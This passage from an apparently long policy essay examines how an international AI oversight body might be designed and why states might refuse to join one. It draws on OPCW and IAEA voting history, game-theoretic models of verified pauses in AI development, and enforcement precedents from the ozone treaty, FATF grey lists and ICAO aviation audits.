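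The OPCW's next major dispute was over whether it should assign blame for chemical attacks. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint UN-OPCW team did assign blame, including to the Syrian government, until Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the team's renewal in the Security Council in 2017. Britain then called a special conference of OPCW members, who voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria.

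Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that members were rewriting the treaty without formally amending it. Supporters replied that the treaty bans the use of chemical weapons and requires members to ensure compliance, which they can hardly do if nobody may identify who used them. Both readings are arguable, and whether the vote was itself politicisation or prevented one state's veto from shielding an ally depends on which is correct.

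Later in 2018, Russia and China tried to have the decision reviewed but were outvoted, and members approved funding for the new team. In 2020 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks in 2017. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights the following year. The OPCW could do no more, because it cannot impose sanctions itself and Russia could still veto them in the Security Council. Syria also refused to let the team into the country.

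The agency's new role led to more attacks on its credibility. Two former inspectors claimed that managers had suppressed doubts about whether there had been a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, and Russia promoted their account. An OPCW inquiry rejected it and found that both men had breached confidentiality. A separate OPCW team, which identifies who carried out chemical attacks, later held Syria's air force responsible. Few outsiders can check such a dispute for themselves, and few could check one between inspectors about a secret AI model.

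### The dispute over which forum should govern AI

Governments have not yet agreed where an AI body should sit, and the argument is already political. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one American and one Chinese resolution on AI, both by consensus, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2025 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a text on digital technology by 174 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025).

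A year later the same committee approved Russia's draft on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relayed the UN's press release of 25 November. 72news.ru dated the vote to 24 November and reported 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and Brazil, India and China voted for it. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

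The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing states together to discuss the non-military uses of AI in development. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for broader access for developing countries. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft also covers technology transfer and "digital sovereignty".

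The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. It may have meant open-source software, since Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged complaints during the negotiations that the text focused too much on it. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Russia replied that it was not duplicating any process, and Chumakov said that negotiators had removed the most problematic passages.

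Countries' votes on the draft did not simply reflect whether they supported UN governance of AI. Chumakov accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay important decisions, but the record does not support this for all of them. Norway voted against the draft two months after its prime minister had helped launch the Call for Control. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. EconoTimes reported that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next dialogue.

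The American objection to global governance is more fundamental. During the February vote on the scientific panel, the US representative said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (Broadband Breakfast, *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*). In late 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution on military AI, having supported a similar one the year before. Its delegation warned of a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). On this view, governments should not hand their responsibilities to international organisations, and a country that leads in AI should be free to develop it quickly. This position leaves room for direct talks with China, in which the United States would not face a majority of countries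 without frontier developers.

China wants rules centred on the UN. Its ambassador there, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" in 2024, as Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reported. At the Security Council in September 2026, Fu said that opposition to common rules helped certain major powers trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China also has a direct interest, because the United States was restricting exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds when President Xi spoke in Shanghai in July against stretching the idea of national security in AI, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) pointed out.

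China is also building its own organisation. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xi presented it as a response to the call of the Global South, and InfoCom reported that he also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. Chinese state media announced in July that WAICO had been created, but whether the agreement has entered into force is unconfirmed. WAICO's published aims do not mention inspections. If it later began to write standards, its location and China's leading role would invite the same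 suspicion that China directs at the United States.

Many developing countries complain that others make the rules without them. In the Second Committee, Cuba said they need a meaningful role in both creating AI and setting its rules, and the Group of 77 had made a similar demand in February. Guterres supported them in Shanghai, saying "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The complaint builds on an older grievance about the World Trade Organization, where a few large economies used to negotiate texts informally and then present them to everyone else. AllAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* recalls that African ministers refused to join the consensus in Seattle in 1999, and the talks collapsed.

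Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, gives a more recent example. When the US government eased its June export-control order against Anthropic, it first authorised access to the company's most capable model for roughly a hundred American institutions. Other governments had no say in the order or in how it was eased.

Stubb tried to keep the support of all these groups by leaving the forum undecided. According to DCNews, he told Politico that he would personally prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but that the options should stay open so that people would not reject the body merely because it came under the UN. DCNews took this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre suggested that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 could take up the subject, since both groups are more focused than the UN. Leaving the forum undecided makes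 the Call easier to sign, but it only postpones the choice. Countries that want equal votes and countries that reject UN authority can support the same wording now and disagree once someone drafts a treaty.

### Reserved seats, supermajorities and a body outside the UN

Reserving board seats for the leading AI states, as the IAEA does for the leading nuclear states, would give the United States and China a reason to take part. They could defend their interests on the board and would have less need to cut off funds or attack the director. But the states with the most to hide would then permanently judge every state, including themselves. Barring members from voting on their own cases would help, but it would also make the seats less attractive.

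AI also has no obvious group of ten leading countries. The United States and China are so far ahead in computing power that any cutoff below them would be nearly arbitrary and open to the kind of argument by which South Africa lost its seat. A published measure, recalculated every few years, would leave the board less discretion, but the outcome would still depend heavily on whether the measure counted chips, models or researchers.

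Supermajority voting requires more than a simple majority, often two thirds or three quarters. It is meant to stop a narrow coalition from using a body against its opponents. In past votes, how well it worked depended on whether the threshold was a share of the votes cast or of all members.

| Decision | For and against | Share of votes cast | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW dismisses its director, 2002 | 48–7 | 87% | 33% |
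| IAEA finds Iran in non-compliance, 2005 | 22–1 | 96% | 63% |
| IAEA refers Iran to the Security Council, 2006 | 27–3 | 90% | 77% |
| OPCW gains the power to assign blame, 2018 | 82–24 | 77% | 42% |
| IAEA finds Iran in non-compliance, 2025 | 19–3 | 86% | 54% |
| UN committee approves the Russian AI draft, 2026 | 79–57 | 58% | 41% |

Every decision by the two agencies would have passed under a rule requiring two-thirds of votes cast. Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all members, only the 2006 referral would have passed. The stricter rule would have kept Bustani in his post, but it would also have stopped the OPCW from naming those behind chemical attacks and blocked both findings against Iran.

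A high voting threshold also gives blocs a veto. Some decisions under the high seas treaty need a three-quarters majority, and AllAfrica calculates that Africa, which had 22 of the 104 parties (21%), could block them alone if its share reached a quarter. This protects small countries, but a powerful country accused of a violation could also use it if it had enough allies. Different thresholds for different decisions would make more sense. Dismissing a director could require two thirds of all members, while an inspection could go ahead unless a large majority voted to stop it, as under the OPCW's rule on challenge inspections.

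A small technical body outside the UN could start with the countries that already test frontier models. It could employ specialists without 193 governments contesting every appointment, and it might be acceptable to an American government that denies the UN's competence. But most countries would again have no part in writing the rules, and they would have little reason to trust a finding against one of them. A few founding members would also pay for the body and supply most of its experts.

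Distance from the UN does not guarantee independence either. The OPCW is not a UN agency, and the IAEA is an autonomous organisation with its own board and budget, yet governments put pressure on both. Accascina proposes a small evaluation unit inside the UN, using staff and equipment from existing bodies such as the UN's International Computing Centre. AI companies would extend their voluntary testing agreements with the American and British institutes to this unit. He asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance as those two. His unit would answer the complaint of exclusion better than a body outside the UN, but it would need money from the UN, which is in financial trouble, and permission from companies whose home government rejects UN oversight.

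## Why states may refuse to join

A body with fair voting rules and independent inspectors still cannot bind a country that stays outside it. Ho and colleagues expected governments to hesitate to join because advanced AI promises large geopolitical gains. In 2023, opponents of national AI regulation were already arguing that it would make their country less competitive, and the same argument can be made against international rules. Governments may refuse for at least four reasons, and a measure that addresses one may not address the others.

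### Four reasons for refusal

A state may refuse to join because it wants to free-ride, benefiting from other states' restraint without restraining itself. If 30 countries limit the training of dangerous models, a country outside the agreement also becomes safer, and its companies can take business that foreign competitors have given up. Free-riding is easier for a small AI power than for a large one. If the United States openly refused to join, China would have little reason to hold back, and there would be no restraint left to benefit from. Inspections do not deter a free-rider, because it has not agreed to any limits it could be caught breaking. The remedy is to make staying outside less attractive, for example by reserving some benefits for members.

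Another state may be willing to accept limits but fear that a rival will cheat in secret, for instance by training a model with more compute than the agreement allows. Such a state needs inspections that are likely to uncover cheating early enough for it to respond. Benefits for members do not address this fear, because a rival that cheated in secret would receive them too.

A country that leads in AI may refuse to join an agreement because it fears losing its lead, even if every member complies. Under a common ceiling on capabilities, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. Even perfect inspections would not prevent this, because the follower would be obeying the rules. To win over the leader, an agreement would have to preserve its advantage, perhaps by freezing both countries at their current levels, or compensate it for the loss. The follower has reason to object to a freeze,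 which would keep it behind.

Finally, a government may not believe that the danger is serious. It then sees restraint as a sacrifice with no benefit, and inspections as a further burden. Evidence such as a test it can repeat itself or a well-documented accident might change its mind. Politicised scientific panels therefore also make states less likely to join.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) distinguished two kinds of problem. In the first, states want the same outcome and only need to settle on a common standard, so professional norms and voluntary standards may be enough. In the second, each state gains by breaking the rules while others keep them, so an agreement needs rewards and penalties. They expected AI to be mostly the second kind, because advances in commercial AI spread quickly into military technology.

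### A two-state example

In a simple example, two states each choose between restraint and racing. Each receives a payoff of 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 0. The numbers are invented and stand for everything a government cares about, including security, growth and survival.

If neither state can detect cheating, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. A state that races scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also races. Both therefore race and score 1, although both would score 3 if they held back.

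Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, and both states return to racing if they detect it. The expected payoff from cheating is then 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. Restraint is worth 3, so cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* reaches 1/3. If racing alone is worth 10, because the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, the expected payoff from cheating is 10 − 9*p*, and *p* must be at least 7/9 to deter it. Inspectors who catch half of all cheating would therefore deter it in the first case but not in the second.

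Unsafe AI might also harm the country that built it. Suppose this lowers the value of racing alone to 2. A state that expects its rival to comply now prefers restraint, which is worth 3. But a state that expects its rival to race still prefers to race, because restraint alone is worth 0. This is a trust dilemma with two stable outcomes, in which both states hold back or both race. With these numbers, restraint is worthwhile if each state thinks the other is at least as likely to hold back as to race, so reassurance matters more here than penalties.

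The table adds two more extreme cases. In every row, mutual restraint pays 3 and restraint alone pays 0.

| What governments believe | Racing alone pays | Mutual racing pays | What restraint requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not dangerous, so restraint only wastes progress | 5 | 4 | No chance of detection is high enough |
| Racing is risky, but the winner gains a great deal | 10 | 1 | At least a 7/9 chance of detection |
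| Racing is risky, and the winner gains moderately | 4 | 1 | At least a 1/3 chance of detection |
| Unsafe AI harms the winner too | 2 | 1 | Each trusts the other |
| A race would probably ruin both | 2 | −1 | Nothing, since restraint pays whatever the rival does |

Beliefs about risk therefore change the kind of game as well as the payoffs. The quality of inspectors, or trust between the two governments, decides the outcome only in cases between the top row, where inspectors don't help, and the bottom row, where they aren't needed.

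Two governments may also disagree about the payoff from racing alone. If one puts it at 2 and the other, less worried government puts it at 4, the less worried one will race unless it fears detection. The more worried one will expect this and race too, although it would otherwise have kept the agreement on trust. Inspections can partly make up for the disagreement, because the less worried government would still comply if the chance of detection were at least 1/3. But inspections cannot do so if that government sees no danger at all.

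More elaborate models show the same pattern. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always develop AI unsafely earn 68 each if nothing goes wrong, while two who always develop it safely earn 59 each. Without a risk of catastrophe, the players have no reason to agree to be safe. Once the risk from always developing AI unsafely exceeds about 13%, both would do better by agreeing to be safe, though the unsafe choice remains tempting in every round.

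In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when this risk is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can happen in between. They also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. They thought their results might also apply to the United States and China, but did not model governments.

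### Gan's model of a pause that becomes harder to keep

The two-state example treats the chance of detection as fixed and leaves out how long a state has to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan added time to the problem by considering two countries that agree to pause frontier development for 36 months while continuing safety research. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. At the start of the pause, the best models can automate the engineering work of building new models.

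The follower progresses through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas. In Gan's main example, borrowed ideas account for 81% of its initial progress. As the follower closes the gap, it has less left to copy, so if the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original delay. The leader would have those 12 months to discover any secret advance by the follower and restart its own programme.

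Before the pause, the leader proposes how much monitoring there should be, and the follower accepts or refuses. Both pay for the monitoring. Each then chooses whether to comply or advance in secret. If monitors discover a secret advance in time, the other country restarts and the race resumes. Gan assigned payoffs of 2.5 to cooperation, 3.2 to a secret advance that succeeds, 1 to an open race and 0.6 to waiting while the rival advances. The outcomes rank in the same order as in the two-state example, where the payoffs were 3, 4, 1 and 0, and the required chance of detection is similar, at about 32%.

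The longer a pause lasts, the less time the leading country has to detect a secret programme by the follower. Gan assumed that both countries keep building data centres during the pause, so that their compute doubles every six months. The gap in capabilities stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the gap faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at once, 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. By then the leader would have lost more than half of its time to respond, although an outside observer would see no change in the balance between the two countries.

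Monitors must therefore work faster to keep the chance of timely detection at 32%. At the start of the pause, they can take an average of 31 months to discover a secret programme, because that still gives them about a one in three chance of finding it within 12 months. After two years, the average must fall to 15 months. But faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's figures, neither will pay for an average shorter than 18 months. The required monitoring becomes too expensive 18.9 months into the pause, and cooperation can no longer last.

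Gan examined two ways of extending this period. The first is for the follower to match the leader's safety research and let inspectors check that it does, which makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and extends the period to month 25.5. The second is to halve the cost of monitoring, which extends the period to month 31.8 even without the extra safety research. Doing both would not extend it further in this example. After month 31.8, a follower that cheated could not catch up before the 36-month pause ended and the leader restarted, so the game no longer applies.

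Other changes to the assumptions can shorten the period or prevent an agreement from starting.

| Change to Gan's main example | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Matched and verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
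| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader would gain 55% of the control in an open race, instead of half | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

These dates are illustrations, not predictions of how long a real treaty would last. Gan invented the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and wrote that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The general result requires fewer assumptions. If compute grows while capabilities stand still, a country that cheats later takes less time to catch up. Limiting the growth of compute as well would slow this decline in catch-up time, but both countries would have to give up more.

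Gan also assumed that being overtaken even temporarily would be decisive. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. If only that final achievement mattered, the follower would gain little from its secret advance. The model has no false alarms, and its cost of monitoring does not include the risk that inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets.

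In this model, a 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. A cautious leader might insist on much better monitoring than the model requires.

A greater danger can make cooperation harder. In the game, Gan put the chance of catastrophe in an open race at 40%, but the simulation based on the AI Futures Project's scenario puts it at 80%. At that level, a leader that discovered cheating would prefer to keep waiting, since restarting would probably destroy both countries. The follower knows this and could cheat without fear. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and rising monitoring costs end cooperation in month 10.4. The same thing happens in the two-state example if the payoff from mutual racing is −1 but the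 payoff from racing alone is still 4, so shared fear of a race protects an agreement only if a country that races alone is in danger too.

The paper is a new preprint by a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and checked the output. Its numbers deserve little weight until other researchers have tested them. It is more useful as a reason for negotiators to ask whether monitoring that works on the first day of a pause will still be fast enough two years later.

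### What the leader and the follower want

A state that does not know whether it will win an AI race may want to limit the race in case it loses. Emery‑Xu and colleagues compared this position to choosing a society's laws without knowing one's own place in it. As the state becomes more confident of winning, it has less reason to want limits and may prefer weaker rules, or rules that mainly keep others out. Export controls on chips suit a leader because they slow its rivals without restricting its own laboratories.

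American statements in 2026 fit this description fairly well. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He presented AI as a race that one side would win. Trump agreed to the incident channel with Xi that month but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

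Disbelief in the risk is another reason states may refuse to join. Deccan Chronicle's *US Totally Rejects Global AI Governance* reported that in February Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, criticised AI policy that focuses on "safety and speculative risks". He argued that such policy protected established companies and kept developing countries out of the AI economy. In his September speech, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all". The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that there was no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

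None of these arguments depends on China cheating. Better inspections alone would therefore probably not change the American position, since they would not preserve the lead or persuade officials that the danger is real. But the administration does not dismiss every risk. Kratsios told the Council the administration was working with companies to test new models. On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue with China should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges can reduce danger without requiring the United States to slow down.

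*Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) noted that China is more open to international oversight. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi's attitude. At the Security Council, Fu Cong complained about powers protecting their lead. One would expect this complaint from a country that is behind, because common rules would restrict the leader too.

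A follower's interests also depend on the proposed rules. A ceiling that it has not reached does not yet constrain it and gives it time to catch up, whereas an immediate freeze would keep it in second place. In Gan's analysis of unequal stakes, if the leader would gain more control than the follower in an open race, and cooperation preserves the same division, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat. China's support for oversight in principle is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a freeze or foreign inspectors in its data centres.

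Leaders may have reasons to hold back that followers lack. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can advance to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then wait, while the other keeps racing until it catches up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar situation between states. A leader that is likely to win anyway can pause to avoid a catastrophe, but the follower may see that pause as its only chance to overtake. Racing was most likely in their model when the two were nearly level.

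A large lead in AI makes an agreement less attractive to the United States, but it would also make one safer to try. In Gan's model, a larger lead generally gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. If Trump is right about the size of the American lead, the United States has more room for restraint than a country with a narrow lead.

### Whether refusal is rational

Sceptics argue that a state can understand the danger and still be right to refuse, because if it joins and a rival continues in secret, it ends up weaker and no safer. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used this argument against a pause on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically important work. According to Roussel and colleagues, it warned that a unilateral American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that shortly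 after campaigners called for a prohibition, the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion.

Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The great powers have also never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the IAEA carries out in other countries. On the sceptics' view, governments give up only weapons they can do without, which may not include advanced AI.

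The usual reply to the sceptics is that they have misjudged states' incentives. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence makes strategic sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But a technology that powerful would also carry the greatest risk of war or loss of control. The paper concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to cooperate as long as the other does too.

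Roussel and colleagues argued that whether governments race to build superintelligence or pause depends on how bad they think a loss of control would be. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two rival governments may both pause out of self-interest if they consider catastrophe much worse than losing the race, but they race if they fear their rival more. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can count on winning.

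Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. They also claimed that fear of losing control over AI is growing, citing open letters and opinion polls. In one poll, 64% of Americans said developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But governments decide whether to join a treaty, and Trump mocked such fears at the UN four months after the paper appeared.

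The reply is strongest against the claim that refusing to join is always rational. The American Enterprise Institute warned about a unilateral pause, which exposes a country in a way that a mutual, verified pause does not. But the reply does not refute a government's sincere belief that the risk is small, and even in a trust dilemma, both states will race if neither trusts the other. Modest steps such as exchanging test results could help with both problems by providing evidence about the risk and giving each government some experience of the other keeping its word.

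The historical argument is also less conclusive than it looks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear warheads once each could survive an attack and retaliate. Emery‑Xu and colleagues explained that an additional warhead was then worth little, so neither country had much to gain by racing. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a point where further advances add little. If each advance makes the next one easier and more valuable, the leading state has a growing incentive to refuse limits, whereas a government that expects the advantage to level off would give up less by accepting them.

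## What could persuade states to join

Other governments can persuade a reluctant state to join by rewarding members or penalising states that stay outside. Both approaches work better on free-riders than on governments that fear secret cheating or losing a lead. Governments have tried both in protecting the ozone layer, fighting money laundering and making air travel safer, and economists have measured some of the effects.

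### Trade limits and money in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was a treaty to cut, and later to end, the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols and to clean electronics. Countries outside the treaty could have benefited from members' cuts without making their own, and could have attracted factories from member countries.

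The negotiators therefore restricted trade with non-members in *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, that they would no longer import from non-members, and to examine whether they could ban products made with but not containing CFCs. A state can continue to trade without joining if it shows that it is keeping to the limits.

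The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals it restricted. But according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), very few of these countries apart from Mexico joined before 1990, despite the grace period and the trade limits. India and China, which had almost 40% of the world's population, made clear that they would join only with enough financial help.

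In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create a fund that pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China joining. Membership then grew quickly, to 163 countries by 1997 and to every UN member by 2009.

South Korea is the best example of the trade limits persuading a state to join. Its own production was growing, from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adaptation to cost much more than the fund would pay. However, it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later, the members decided that a ban on products made with CFCs was not feasible, partly because nobody can detect whether a manufacturer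 cleaned a circuit board with them. The threat to its electronics exports had therefore persuaded South Korea to join before anyone established that customs officers could not enforce the ban.

The OECD could not separate the effect of the trade limits from the effects of the money, public concern about the ozone layer and new substitutes for CFCs. American manufacturers had predicted that replacing CFCs would be slow and expensive, but many did it sooner and more cheaply than expected. By contrast, a government that gives up a more capable AI model has no obvious substitute for it.

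The grace period also allowed consumption of CFCs and related chemicals to rise between 1986 and 1994, by 95% in China and 193% in India. The ozone layer could withstand this because the damage depends on the total amount released, and both countries had started from a low level. A ten-year grace period for training dangerous AI models would be far riskier, since a single model might cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. Extra time makes more sense for setting up a regulator or reporting on ordinary systems.

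The fund still operates, and its members agreed on a record budget of just under $1 billion at their 35th meeting, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The estimates for 2027–2029 that UNEP presented in July 2026 start at $1.2 billion. Rich countries that want to attract members this way should expect to pay for decades.

### Grey lists and aviation audits

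FATF, which sets rules against money laundering, puts pressure on states without relying on a treaty. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its standards, mostly through regional bodies. FATF evaluates their laws and how well they apply them, and publishes two lists of those with serious weaknesses. Countries on the grey list have agreed to correct the weaknesses under supervision. Those on the blacklist are not cooperating, and FATF asks other countries to take measures against them.

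Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, but it still hurts a country because banks and investors face more checks and more risk when they do business there. Some banks stop serving customers there.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The paper measures flows against quarterly GDP, so a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. The estimate covers 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017. Kida and Paetzold used a statistical method to select which other influences on capital flows, such as economic growth and American interest rates, to control for.

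Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, found a much smaller fall of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or roughly $0.3–0.7 billion for the same country. Their estimate is lower partly because they tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the adjustments that banks make while FATF is still evaluating a country. Kida and Paetzold recounted that earlier studies had found anything from no consistent effect to a fall of about 15% in bank inflows. There is therefore better evidence that a penalty exists than of how large it is.

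After FATF removes a country from its grey list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows return, according to Lagarda and Verastegui, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. This gives governments a strong reason to avoid being listed but a weaker one to reform once they are on the list. The fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade. FATF has never grey-listed the United States or China. Lagarda and Verastegui also point out that these estimates do not establish that listing reduces money laundering.

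An AI body could publish a similar list of countries with weak oversight, but the list would matter only if companies had their own reasons to react to it. Banks fear fines for handling criminal money. Cloud providers, insurers and investors would need a similar reason to avoid badly regulated AI developers, which probably requires liability laws in their home countries.

In aviation, governments enforce the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which cannot ground aircraft itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) uses this system as one of its models for AI. ICAO audits how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft, and publishes the results. The US aviation regulator makes its own assessment against ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States. China and the EU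 have related rules. A state that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards.

States that fail an audit can also get help. After a 2016 audit found serious weaknesses in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and the country resolved the problem. The overall effect of the audits is hard to measure, because national regulators, airlines and airports all contribute to safety. Trager and colleagues cited broader evidence from a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims.

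### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would apply these methods to civilian AI. Under their approach, called jurisdictional certification, the organisation would certify that a state regulates AI to an agreed standard, rather than certifying individual companies.

The organisation would first write the standards with national regulators, companies and outside researchers. The standards could require each state to license companies that train large models, the models themselves and the data centres that run them. Each state would then turn the standards into national law and could choose its own legal methods.

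The organisation would then examine the state's law and its enforcement, as FATF does. National regulators would continue to deal with companies, so an international inspector would not normally see a frontier developer's secrets. Countries that could not afford a specialised regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

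Certified states would refuse to import products made with an uncertified state's AI anywhere in the supply chain. They could also stop selling that state advanced chips and other things developers need. Participating states would impose these restrictions through their own laws.

The strictest version makes enforcement a condition of certification. A state that continued to trade freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. Normally, each government is tempted to leave punishing violators to others. Here punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. However, a large market could bring down the system by leaving, because other states would have to choose between trading freely with it and keeping their certificates, and many might choose trade.

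The import ban would also face the problem that defeated the ban on products made with CFCs. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part or write a program. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on selling an AI service is easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with it.

Leaving national regulators to inspect companies makes the proposal more acceptable to the United States, China and the companies themselves (two of the paper's 12 authors worked at Microsoft). But it gives each country less assurance about the other. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency to a lift inspector and said that a notice saying the owner had checked the lift himself would be less credible. Washington and Beijing would have the same reason to doubt certificates based on the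 work of each other's regulators. The proposal also leaves out military AI, which the two governments fear most from each other.

### The tipping point of a club

Certified states would form a club, a group that gives its members benefits it withholds from outsiders. The larger the club's share of the world market, the more pressure it puts on outsiders to join. Suppose a state values access to the whole world market at 10 and would lose 4 by complying with the club's rules. A club with 30% of the market can withhold access worth 3, so the state stays out. If the club has more than 40%, the state would lose more from exclusion than from compliance, so it joins.

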